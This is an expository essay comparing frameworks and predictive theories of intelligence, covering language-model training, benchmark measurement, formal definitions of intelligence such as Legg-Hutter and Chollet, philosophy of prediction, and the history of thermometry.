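# Frameworks for Discussing Intelligence and Predictive Theories of Intelligence

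## What separates a framework from a predictive theory

A framework is a set of concepts and distinctions for describing a subject, such as a doctor's division of illnesses into infectious and inherited ones. A predictive theory takes measurable inputs and yields specific results that observation could show to be wrong. For example, an astronomer can use the laws of motion to calculate where Mars will be next March.

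The study of intelligence has many frameworks but very little predictive theory. People describe minds in terms of goals, plans, learning and general ability, and most of these words are far older than computers. But nobody can calculate how intelligent a brain or a program will be from a description of it. Nguyen (2026), a Google DeepMind researcher, points out in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that in most sciences reliable technology came after theoretical understanding. In artificial intelligence (AI), the results came first, largely through experiment, and people still dispute what the field's central words mean.

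This matters more because people use the words to argue about machines that don't exist yet as well as those that do, and some conclude that future machines could end human life. That raises two questions. Can a vocabulary for intelligence be legitimate without a theory of intelligence? And how much confidence about future machines does each kind of knowledge support, from vocabulary alone to test scores, fitted curves, and whatever fragments of theory exist?

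### How training a language model works

Much of the current argument concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable values, called parameters. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), four things determine how training changes these parameters: the architecture, the data, the objective and the learning rule. The architecture is the form of the function. The data, for a language model, are an enormous body of text. The objective is a number that measures how badly the function performs on the data, and the learning rule is the procedure for changing the parameters to reduce this number.

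Training starts from random parameters. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, where a piece is a word or part of a word. The computer then compares this with the piece that really came next. The usual error is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right piece: about 0.22 if that probability was 80 percent, 0.69 if it was 50 percent, 4.6 if it was 1 percent. The average of these errors is the training loss. The computer works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss, makes all the changes at once, and repeats the whole procedure a very large number of times. In symbols, one step is

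$$\theta^{(t+1)} = \theta^{(t)} - \eta \nabla \mathcal{L}(\theta^{(t)})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, $\nabla \mathcal{L}$ for its slope with respect to each parameter, and $\eta$ for the size of the step.

The logarithm is there for a reason. Suppose the training simply rewarded the model in proportion to the probability it gave to the truth, and suppose one outcome really happens eight times in ten. A model that reports 80 percent for it and 20 percent for the alternative earns 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 on average. A model that reports 100 percent earns 0.8, so the training would teach it to overclaim. With the logarithm, reporting 100 percent brings an infinite penalty the first time it is wrong, and the best strategy is to report the true 80. The example comes from *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, a page on the website of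 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. (The page gives 0.64 where the sum comes to 0.68, which doesn't affect the point.)

Nobody writes grammar or chemistry into the model at any stage. After this first phase, called pre-training, developers post-train the model by training it on examples of instructions and good responses and reinforcing the behaviour that human raters prefer.

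Compute is the number of arithmetic operations needed to train or run a model. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. A capability is what an AI system can do on a stated kind of task under stated conditions. The conditions matter because a model with a web browser and an hour to work may manage things that the same model can't do in one quick reply.

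### Four grades of knowledge

Companies use claims such as "system A is more intelligent than system B" to sell products. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, presents the model as the most intelligent in the world. The conclusions we can draw from such a claim depend on whether it is based on a vocabulary, a measure, an empirical law or an explanatory theory.

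With only a vocabulary, the claim that A is more intelligent than B works for lopsided cases. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this use in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* Over thirty years, humans won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees won none, and a word for whatever makes the difference is useful even if nobody understands the cause. People made fire, and were burned by it, before they knew the chemistry of combustion. For comparing particular systems, *Doesn't intelligence consist of multiple skills?*, on the same site, offers the rule of thumb that if one sibling is better at one thing and the other at two thousand, it's a little silly to insist that they are equally intelligent. The claim therefore means that A can do nearly everything B can and a great deal more, and it would be refuted by a wide range of things that B does and A can't. When each system is better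 in some areas, the claim has no settled meaning and no observation could refute it.

That last situation is common. Some researchers judged in 2023 that GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, was an early and incomplete form of general intelligence, while the AI researcher Yann LeCun held that current systems were not as smart as a house cat. Nguyen suggests that they were using one name for different facets of intelligence, and that the researchers meant breadth of performance while LeCun meant reasoning and planning. Nguyen also suggests that separate words would make such disputes more precise without ending them.

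The investor Keith Adams, in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2026), raises the more fundamental objection that no concept in mathematics or computer science corresponds to "intelligence", so nobody can prove theorems about it, compute bounds on what it can achieve, or test for its presence. He contrasts it with "hardness", which complexity theorists define by the number of steps and the memory that a problem demands of any computer, however clever its program. He argues that people should have a formalism at least that strict before they take extreme measures against AI. Adams is right about the theorems, and the comparison with fire doesn't answer him, since a person who knew only the word "fire" couldn't have calculated how far a given fire would spread. But his objection shows only that the word has limited uses, not that it refers to nothing. And as he says himself,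 hard problems limit humans and machines alike, so we can't infer from hardness alone how far a machine could outdo people on everything else.

A measure replaces the word with numbers. The numbers are useful only to the extent that relations among them match relations among the things being measured, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* describes how much this can vary. The Mohs scale is ordinal, meaning that it ranks minerals by hardness from 1 to 10, but the gap between 3 and 4 needn't equal the gap between 8 and 9. The Celsius scale is an interval scale because its degrees are equally spaced, but its zero point is arbitrary, so an object at 60 °C is not twice as hot as one at 30 °C. Only a ratio scale, such as kilograms or kelvins, can show that one thing has twice as much of a quantity as another.

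A benchmark score counts tasks solved. As a measure of intelligence it is at best ordinal, since nobody has shown that going from 50 to 55 takes the same gain in ability as going from 60 to 65. Even the order can depend on which tests are included. The company Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into one "intelligence index", and in September 2026 it revised the mix twice within about a week. According to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 66 to 61 before the revisions. Four days later, after the company had added new tests and dropped one that had become too easy, the lead was 57 to 55. Three days after that, with two more tests added, the models were tied at 53.

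Single benchmarks disagree in the same way. In the comparison table of Journal du Net's *GPT-6 Astra vs Claude Fable 5.1*, Astra leads 64.6 to 52.6 percent on a test of scientific computing work but trails 57.2 to 65.0 on Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects. Results for the two models' successors were also split in November. Claude Fable 5.2 topped the Artificial Analysis index at 65, as PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, while OpenAI reported that its GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) adds that Astra's score on that test covered 122 tasks and Fable's only 113. So when the sentence is based on a measure, it means that A outscored B on these tasks under these conditions. Rerunning the tests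 could refute it. Extending it to other tasks requires separate evidence that the scores are correlated.

An empirical law is a regularity fitted to data, such as a curve, that predicts within its range without explaining why it holds. Under Boyle's law, for example, halving the volume of a gas at a constant temperature doubles its pressure. The best-known counterparts in AI are scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to the compute, data and parameters used to train it. Such a law can make a claim about a system nobody has built testable. If A and B follow the same recipe and A gets ten times the compute, A's loss should be lower by a specific amount. Training A and finding its loss well off the curve would refute the claim. However, the law predicts only loss, so a prediction about intelligence also requires an account of how the two are related. And because the law doesn't explain why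 it holds, it can't be used to tell where it will fail. Nguyen notes that most regularities in this field hold only in closely related settings, unlike gravity, which both pulls a stone to the ground and holds the Moon in its orbit.

An explanatory theory derives the law from the underlying mechanism. Physicists explained Boyle's law by treating a gas as a collection of moving molecules. They could use the same model to predict that the law would fail at high densities, where the size of the molecules and the attraction between them start to matter. A theory of this kind for AI would derive from the four ingredients of training what A and B will each be able to do, including on tasks nobody has tried, and what would have happened with different data. Any incorrect result would count against the theory.

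No predictive theory of intelligence exists, and the technology writer Kevin Kelly has raised this as an objection to confident forecasts. Simon and colleagues expect a theory of deep learning to arrive, but admit that theory still plays little part in everyday practice. Their optimism is reasonable, because engineers can record every parameter and every step of a training run, so the obstacle is complexity rather than hidden information. The mathematics of extremely wide networks, for example, already predicts how the best step size changes as a model grows. But the theory they foresee would describe coarse statistics of training and performance, and it could achieve that without defining "more intelligent".

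### Babylonian forecasts and Ionian explanations

The grades are not successive stages. A subject can have accurate laws without an explanation, or a rich explanation without laws. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin illustrated both cases with examples from ancient astronomy in *Foresight and Understanding* (1961).

The Babylonians had the laws. They kept astronomical diaries, systematic records of observations that *Globalization of Ancient Knowledge* calls the foundation of their astronomy. The volumes that the historian Alexander Jones reviews run from 652 to 165 BC. Long records reveal cycles. Eclipses tend to recur after 223 lunar months, a little over eighteen years, and someone who knows this can work out when to expect one by counting, without knowing what the Moon is or why it goes dark.

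Anaximander, a philosopher from Ionia on the eastern shore of the Aegean, taught in the sixth century BC that the Sun and Moon were openings in great wheels of fire, and that an eclipse happened when an opening became blocked. This explained what an eclipse is but gave no date for the next one. *On early Greek astronomy* reports the historian D. R. Dicks's view that the Ionians took very little notice of observation and might have avoided some of their wilder fancies if they had taken more. In *The Fabric of the Heavens*, a history of astronomy that the blog Science 2.0 quotes, Toulmin and June Goodfield traced the difference partly to employment. Mesopotamian rulers kept professional astronomers because they wanted calendars and omens, while the Ionians had no tradition of record-keeping and nobody paying them to forecast.

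A law without a theory can still be very useful, including to later theorists. Jones recounts the 1900 discovery that the Greek astronomer Hipparchus had built his theory of the Moon on numbers from Babylonian forecasting schemes. But Babylonian forecasts worked because the solar system is very stable, and the astronomers could not have learned from their diaries why it was stable or how long it would stay that way. People who extrapolate trends from past AI systems to future ones are in a similar position, with less reason to expect stability. Like the Ionians, people who reason about future AI from concepts alone risk being able to explain any outcome without being able to predict when it will happen.

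### Advance prediction and fitting known facts

The timing of a claim also matters. Philosophers distinguish predicting an observation before it is made from accommodation, which is building a theory to fit facts already known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) reviews the debate over whether this difference is important. In the nineteenth century, William Whewell held that a theory can't correctly predict something surprising by luck. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress mainly the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes later argued that the timing adds nothing, and that hypotheses proposed beforehand just tend to have other support.

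A thought experiment by Patrick Maher shows why Whewell's side is attractive. One person watches 99 coin flips that come out in no apparent order, recites them, and adds that the hundredth will be heads. Another writes down all hundred results before the first flip and gets the first 99 right. Almost everybody would trust the second person more about the hundredth flip. The first person has given no sign of having a method for predicting flips. The chance of guessing 99 flips correctly is $(1/2)^{99}$, or about one in 600 billion billion billion, so the second person probably has a reliable method, unless such methods are even rarer than that.

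Marc Lange then changed the example so that the 99 flips strictly alternated between tails and heads. Both people would then seem about equally believable, because the pattern is plain to see. That suggests the timing of a claim matters only as a sign of whether the claim is a unified whole or a list of separate facts. John Worrall's version of the point is probably the most useful one for theories of intelligence. Theories often contain free parameters, numbers that the core idea leaves open. Data used to set those numbers can't also support the core idea, but a result that follows from the core idea with nothing left to adjust does support it. For example, the planets' occasional backward motion across the sky follows directly from Copernicus's claim that the Earth orbits the Sun, whereas Ptolemy's followers had to add extra circles to account for it.

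The word "intelligence" doesn't specify which tasks count, how much weight each one gets, or what help the system may have. Someone who decides these after seeing the scores can make either of two closely matched systems count as the more intelligent one. A curve fitted to the losses of existing models is also an accommodation, meaning that it fits facts already known. It becomes an advance prediction only when it gives the loss of a model that nobody has trained yet. *State of the field*, a review of the debate, reports that philosophers no longer defend the view that only new predictions support a theory, so an accommodation still provides some support.

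Some claims fall between a framework and a predictive theory. Yudkowsky and Soares point out in their page on prediction and steering that mathematicians knew the special properties of the logarithmic score long before ChatGPT, so someone who knew the theory could have guessed in advance how best to train a machine to predict. This is a fair point in favour of reasoning from concepts, though a guess recorded beforehand would be better evidence than one somebody could have made.

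## Definitions of intelligence and what follows from them

Even without a theory, people can make a vocabulary more precise by replacing its vaguest word with a more exact one. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this explication, and in 1950 he set out four tests for the new word. It should be similar enough to the old word to be used in most of the same cases. It should also be exact, fruitful (useful for stating many general laws), and simple. Justus (2011) points out in *Carnap on concept determination* that Carnap used simplicity only to choose between candidates that did about equally well on the other tests.

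Carnap's example was the word "fish", which once covered almost any animal that lived in water, including whales. Zoologists narrowed it to cold-blooded vertebrates with gills, because those animals have far more in common. The new concept differed from the old one but was much more fruitful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains that, on this view, no replacement is the correct one, and several can coexist for different purposes. The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. His worry applies to intelligence, since someone who proves a theorem about a quantity labelled "intelligence" still has to show that the theorem bears on what people meant by the word.

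Carnap also thought that concepts tend to develop from classifying ("warm") to comparing ("warmer") to measuring ("25 °C"). But he allowed that some psychological concepts might never get an adequate numerical version, in which case it would be better to aim for a good comparative one.

### Prediction and steering

Yudkowsky and Soares define intelligence as the work of prediction and steering. Predicting means anticipating what you will observe, and steering means choosing actions that lead to a particular outcome. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare this with defining an engine as anything that turns non-mechanical energy into motion. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster's muscles differ greatly inside, but they all do that work and a rock doesn't. Similarly, the stock market does the work of prediction for share prices, and the chess program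 Stockfish does the work of steering for chess games. Under this definition, both are intelligent within a narrow area, whether or not they are conscious or resemble humans.

To measure prediction, you need the probabilities that a system assigned and a record of what happened. The logarithmic score that developers use to train language models works for any forecaster. Take the earlier example of an event with a probability of 0.8, where a score equal to the stated probability rewarded exaggeration. Under the logarithmic score, the averages for saying 80 percent and for saying 99 percent are

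$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx -0.50$$

$$0.8 \ln 0.99 + 0.2 \ln 0.01 \approx -0.93$$

Scores closer to zero are better, so an honest forecast now beats both an exaggerated one and an overly cautious one, such as 60 percent, which scores about −0.59. In general, if the true probability is $p$ and the forecaster says $q$, the average score is $p \ln q + (1-p)\ln(1-q)$. Its slope with respect to $q$ is $p/q - (1-p)/(1-q)$, which is zero only when $q = p$.

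Some other scoring rules also reward honesty, including one based on squared errors. The logarithm has the further advantage that a forecaster earns the same total whether a question is asked whole or split into parts. If a forecaster gives 0.8 to a blue sky and, given a blue sky, 0.5 to dry ground, then the combination has a probability of 0.4, and $\ln 0.4 = \ln 0.8 + \ln 0.5$.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that good predictors with the same information will tend to converge, because they are all trying to match the same facts. But agents that are equally good at steering can want opposite results, like two generals on opposite sides of a war. To make this point more formally, they cite a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. Suppose an agent can rank any two gambles and never ranks them in a circle. Suppose also that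 a small enough change in probabilities never reverses a firm preference, and that mixing two gambles with the same third one doesn't change which of them the agent prefers. Then we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. For example, if you are indifferent between a pepperoni pizza and a coin flip between a pineapple pizza and nothing, then the utility of pepperoni is exactly halfway between the utilities of pineapple and nothing.

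The theorem adds two things to the definition. First, it excludes some behaviour as inefficient. Yudkowsky and Soares use Aesop's fox, who leaps for some grapes, fails, and decides that they were sour. If the fox later refuses to pay a rabbit a pittance to fetch them, no fixed set of preferences fits both choices, because either he wasted the leap or he is now missing a bargain. Second, the theorem doesn't restrict the utilities, so an agent can satisfy every condition while pursuing anything at all. Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given. The claim that an efficient agent also has coherent beliefs, which the website treats as part of the same theorem, comes from later work by the statistician Leonard Savage. The theorem doesn't establish whether real minds come close to meeting the conditions.

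If a definition of intelligence allows any goal, we can't infer from a system's great competence that its goals are good. The definition doesn't imply that bad goals are likely either, since it leaves open which goals a given training method will produce.

This definition does well on two of Carnap's four tests, simplicity and fit with ordinary usage. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, applied the same tests to six definitions and reached a similar one. Definitions based on prediction did best but failed to explain how a prediction turns into a benefit, so Chen added the ability to gain from one's predictions. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition is weakest on exactness. Any engine's power can be measured in watts, whatever its design. The logarithmic score is a comparable measure for prediction, but only on an agreed list of questions, and it can't be used to decide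 whether a forecaster who is better on weather is better overall than one who is better on share prices. They give no unit for steering.

### Optimisation power in bits

Yudkowsky had proposed a unit for steering years earlier, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). His measure requires a ranking of the possible outcomes from best to worst, and a probability for each outcome in the absence of any steering. You add up the probabilities of all the outcomes at least as good as the one that happened and convert the total to bits:

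$$\text{optimisation power} = -\log_2 P(\text{an outcome at least this good})$$

Reaching the best of 1,024 equally likely outcomes counts as 10 bits of optimisation, because $2^{10} = 1{,}024$. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of reaching the second best of eight, which counts as 2 bits because two of the eight outcomes are at least that good and $2/8 = 1/2^2$.

The figure depends heavily on which outcomes and preferences you put in. Suppose a woman opens a safe with ten switches, each either up or down, and only one of the 1,024 settings opens the door. If the outcomes are the settings and she wanted the safe open, she exerted 10 bits. If the outcomes are instead "open" and "shut", with equal probabilities, she exerted 1 bit. These two cases differ only in how someone chose to list the outcomes. If she was trying to lock the safe, she exerted none, because every other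 setting would have been at least as good for her.

Yudkowsky was aware of the problem with the ranking. If you flip a coin thirty times, whatever sequence comes up had a chance of about one in a billion. Someone could then claim that a hidden mind wanted exactly that sequence and credit the mind with 30 bits. His safeguard is to treat the hidden mind as a hypothesis and test it. He uses some of the evidence to infer what the mind wants and how powerful it is, and the hypothesis is worth having only if it then predicts the remaining evidence better than a simpler description would. This is the same as Worrall's rule about free parameters. If a coin always lands heads, we don't need to attribute a desire for heads to it, because "it always lands heads" is shorter and predicts just as well.

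When the safeguard works, the measure excludes a great deal, but it doesn't account for effort. One commenter complained that it ignores the number of attempts and mostly reflects the size of the problem. A burglar who patiently tries all the settings gets the same 10 bits as one who deduces the right setting from scratches on the switches, though most people would call only the second burglar clever. Another commenter asked how the measure differs from wealth and power, which also let people achieve unlikely things. Yudkowsky answered that he defined intelligence as efficient optimisation across many areas, not as bits in a single area. This definition is closer to the ordinary meaning of the word, but the bits, which are its only exact part, don't measure efficiency or breadth. He also accepted that nobody could calculate the exact figure for most real problems, and valued it as an ideal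 to compare practical methods with.

### Universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who both later worked at Google DeepMind, tried to avoid choosing the tasks by including all of them. Their informal definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) is that intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal version is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

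The agent, $\pi$, is anything that takes in the history so far and chooses a next action, such as a program or a person pressing buttons. Each environment, $\mu$, is a set of rules that determines the observation and reward that follow each action. For example, an environment could be a game in which the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins a dollar if it is right. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight for each extra bit, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts about a thousand times as much as one that takes 20. The agent's universal intelligence,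 $\Upsilon$ (upsilon), is the weighted sum of its expected rewards across all environments in $E$.

Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because nobody can spread a finite total evenly over infinitely many environments. They gave simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data is the best one. For example, almost everybody continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also gives 2, 4, 6, 8, followed by 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they already reward people for preferring simple patterns.

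The definition gives narrow experts very low scores. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores poorly because chess is only one fairly complicated environment among infinitely many, and the machine is useless in the rest. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked will score higher. Many people would accept this result, because Kasparov could still have played well if someone had changed the rules of chess, and Deep Blue couldn't have.

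Nobody can compute $\Upsilon$, even in principle. To find the shortest program for an environment, you would have to check whether each shorter program produces the same environment. Some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine which ones. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the measure as computable only asymptotically. Estimates can approach the true value, but you never know how close they are.

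A deeper problem is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. To define $K$, Legg and Hutter had to pick a reference machine, an idealised computer on which to run the programs. They noted that any such machine can simulate any other using a translation program, so switching machines changes $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits. That change matters little when measuring the complexity of a very long string. But $K$ is an exponent in the formula for intelligence, so a translation program of 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to $2^{100}$. Hibbard (2008) argued that the measure is biased unless the choice of machine is restricted.

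In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), Leike and Hutter showed that an agent's score can depend almost entirely on the choice of machine. They described an environment in which one first action brings full reward forever and the other brings none. We can pick the weights so that this environment has 99.9 percent of the total. Every agent that makes the lucky first choice then scores above 0.999, and every other agent scores below 0.001, however good it is at everything else. With a more elaborate construction, they proved that any agent a computer could run, including one that does nothing, can come as close as you like to the top score on a suitable machine. AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter had designed to get the highest possible score, can come close to the bottom if it uses one machine and the examiner uses another. They called the measure, which Hutter had helped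 to invent, entirely subjective. The obvious remedy is to allow only "natural" machines, but they report that the most serious attempt to define one had failed.

Leike and Hutter proved that no agent A can earn at least as much as another agent B in every environment and more in some. If one could, A would come out ahead whatever machine was chosen to set the weights. But whenever two agents would behave differently, some environment leads both to the point where they diverge, then rewards B's choice forever and A's not at all. So even the claim that humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees depends on leaving out environments designed to favour chimpanzees. That restriction is sensible, since we don't live in such an environment, but it relies on the kind of judgement about which environments matter that the formula was supposed to make unnecessary.

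Other critics object to parts of the definition. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but finds no justification for using Occam's razor to weight those environments. In *On the Definition of Intelligence*, Ng (2025) doubts that the definition fits systems without a clear goal or reward, such as image generators.

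By Carnap's standards, universal intelligence is close to ordinary usage, simple, and exact once someone has chosen a reference machine. It has been fruitful in mathematics but hasn't led to any empirical laws. The mathematical results qualify Adams's complaint that nobody can prove theorems about intelligence, although the most important theorems show how little an intelligence score means. Its main value in arguments about AI is to show that a definition of machine intelligence needn't mention humans, consciousness or any particular mechanism.

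### Skill-acquisition efficiency

The three definitions so far are all about results. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the ARC tests, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that results are the wrong thing to measure, because developers can buy skill with enough training data or by building knowledge in by hand. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at tasks it hasn't met before. In outline, his formula is an average over a chosen range of tasks:

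$$\text{intelligence} \sim \underset{\text{tasks}}{\text{average}} \left[ \frac{\text{skill reached} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}} \right]$$

Generalisation difficulty is how far the task differs from what the system has practised. Under this definition, if two students with the same background get the same exam mark, one after ten hours of study and the other after a thousand, the first is more intelligent. A system that only looks up memorised answers is not intelligent, however many it has memorised, because the generalisation difficulty is zero.

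The exact formula can't be calculated either, since Chollet also defined its terms by the lengths of programs. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker has never heard of anyone measuring generalisation. Chollet's practical answer was the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. To make comparisons between people and machines fairer, the puzzles require only knowledge that Chollet takes to be innate in humans, such as basic geometry and counting.

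*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third version, which replaced the static puzzles with small video games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the actions do and what the goal is. According to *Schema* (2026), there are 25 public games, with 183 levels in total, and 110 games that the organisers withhold. The score for a level is the square of the ratio of a good human player's action count to the AI's. If the human needed 20 actions, an AI that takes 40 gets 25 percent and one that takes 60 gets 11 percent. A level can earn up to 115 percent, but the score for a whole game can't exceed 100 percent, and later levels count for more.

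The tests support Chollet's main point that accuracy can conceal differences between systems. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

It's less clear that the tests measure what his definition describes. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a report on the annual competition built around the tests, treats efficiency in actions as efficiency in learning, but actions are only one part of the denominator in Chollet's fraction. Counting actions leaves out any calculation between moves and everything a model absorbed in training, which for a language model is vastly more text than any person could read. It also combines exploratory moves with moves that carry out a finished plan, so a quick learner who plans badly can get the same score as a slow learner who plans well.

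The input format may also matter, since models often receive the game screen as a grid of numbers, while people see a picture. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines how well systems do on ARC-AGI-3. If that's right, a low score may reflect how a system takes in the screen more than how quickly it learns. The paper also distinguishes the competition results from those of the leading commercial models. In the competition, entrants run their systems offline on one processor for nine hours, on games they haven't seen. The commercial models' results come from the public games, without those limits or standard verification. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more general concern that the tests may measure an aptitude for one class of puzzle.

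Strawson's question of whether the subject has changed also applies here. Ng separates what a system can do now from how efficiently it learned to do it, and notes that a system can be good at either without the other. By Chollet's definition, a machine that needed a million years' worth of reading to become an outstanding chemist is unintelligent, despite its skill at chemistry. Someone predicting whether machines will cope with unfamiliar situations should care about learning efficiency, while someone predicting what machines will be able to do after their developers have spent heavily on data should care more about results. Both sides tend to express these different forecasts as claims about "intelligence".

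### "Intelligent" and "fast"

None of these definitions lets anyone assign a number to a new machine and predict from it what the machine will do, but most useful adjectives had no formula when people started using them. Scott Alexander's essay *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023) defends the ordinary word "intelligence" on these grounds, describing concepts as bundles of useful correlations. "Mike Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" is shorthand for many claims about lifting weights, boxing, wrestling and grip, which will probably all be true or all be false. If the comparison is between Tyson and Arnold Schwarzenegger, some of these claims might be true and others false, and then there may be no answer to who is stronger. Alexander adds that if arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength, and neither had anything to do with winning fights, people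 should stop talking about strength.

By that standard, he thinks, intelligence does about as well as strength. Scores on the verbal and mathematical halves of the SAT, the American college entrance test, have a correlation of 0.72, and the grip strengths of people's two hands have a correlation of 0.76. But the correlations among people have causes such as schooling, health and genes, which machines don't share. Alexander answers that machines have a common cause of their own. Larger networks with more training data get better at many things at once, and GPT-4 beat its predecessors on both halves of the SAT. This is a good reply, though it shows only that these abilities have improved together so far in one family of machines. He can also make it without putting all minds on a single numerical scale.

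Alexander had made a related argument in 2012, writing as Yvain in the comments on XiXiDu's post *The Futility of Intelligence*. XiXiDu thought that you could replace "intelligence" with "magic" in a sentence such as "the AI will use its superior intelligence to gain vast capabilities" without losing any information. Yvain replied that saying a cheetah will win a race because it's fast excludes other explanations, such as a head start, lazy competitors or cheating. Similarly, "General Lee won his battles because he was intelligent" excludes larger numbers, better weapons and luck. Both explanations tell you something, even though you could give deeper ones by describing the cheetah's muscles or the general's brain.

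Another commenter answered that the two cases aren't alike. You can count soldiers and test rifles before a battle. The only obvious way to measure tactical ability is to make generals fight each other repeatedly and see who wins, so saying that a general won because he was the better tactician comes close to saying that he won because he's the kind of general who wins. One in sixteen generals will win four evenly matched battles in a row by chance. Yvain put the chance that such a general was skilled at 93 percent, assuming that skill and luck were equally likely to begin with. But if only one general in a hundred is good enough to win every time, four victories raise the probability to just 14 percent.

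But Yvain also suggested looking at evidence from outside the battles, such as the general's results in chess and war games, his marks at the military academy, and what other generals thought of his tactics. This answers the objection that "intelligent" is just another word for "successful". If people who do well on one set of tasks also do well on quite different ones, then when we call someone intelligent because of the first set, we are predicting how they will do on the second, and we could be wrong. Legg and Hutter give an example in which the more intelligent player does worse. A man offers you twenty ten-dollar notes one at a time, and you keep each note if you say "yes". By the thirteenth note any sensible person is saying "yes", but the man shoots you for your thirteenth "yes". Someone not intelligent enough to spot the pattern might say "no" and live. We would still call the player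 who died more intelligent, so the word can't just mean winning.

XiXiDu's follow-up, *Reply to Yvain on 'The Futility of Intelligence'*, granted that the word "intelligence" has some explanatory power. It made a narrower complaint, which is harder to answer, that you can't use such a vague concept to estimate how likely an AI is to have an advantage or how large the advantage would be. XiXiDu compared the concept to the scripts of *Star Trek*, in which the writers put "tech" wherever the plot needed a solution and left consultants to fill in the jargon later. "Fast" is more useful for making predictions because speed has a unit and a known relation to distance. If a cheetah runs at 25 metres per second and a gazelle with a 50-metre start runs at 20, the cheetah catches it in ten seconds. Nobody knows how to do the same calculation for two generals, or for a machine and the people trying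 to stop it.

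## Is intelligence more like momentum or like evolutionary fitness?

In 2018 the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked whether intelligence is more like momentum or like evolutionary fitness. Physicists define momentum as mass times velocity and can calculate it for a bullet or a planet. Biologists need the concept of fitness just as much, but nobody can examine an animal and write down a simple equation for its fitness. If intelligence is like momentum, there may be a short, exact theory of it that we haven't found yet. If it's like fitness, people may always have to reason about new machines without a formula.

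### Temperature before thermodynamics

Scientists built, compared and improved thermometers for well over a century before they had a theory of what the instruments measured. The philosopher Hasok Chang describes this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

Scientists at first couldn't agree on the temperature at which water boils. When the Royal Society appointed a committee on the problem in 1776, the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. Air pressure explained part of this. Granados Mateo, in *How scientists made temperature measurable*, describes how Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, found that dissolved air mattered too. De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to get the air out. The airless water then reached 112.2 °C before it boiled, explosively. Steam at a standard pressure was a more reliable fixed point than the boiling water.

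Fixed points didn't establish how to measure the temperatures between them. Suppose you fill three thermometers with mercury, alcohol and water, mark 0 and 100 on each at water's freezing and boiling points, and divide the gap into equal degrees. According to the figures in Chang's book, when the mercury reads 50, the alcohol reads 44 and the water reads 26. To know which thermometer is correct, you'd need to know which liquid expands evenly with temperature, and you'd need a correct thermometer to find that out.

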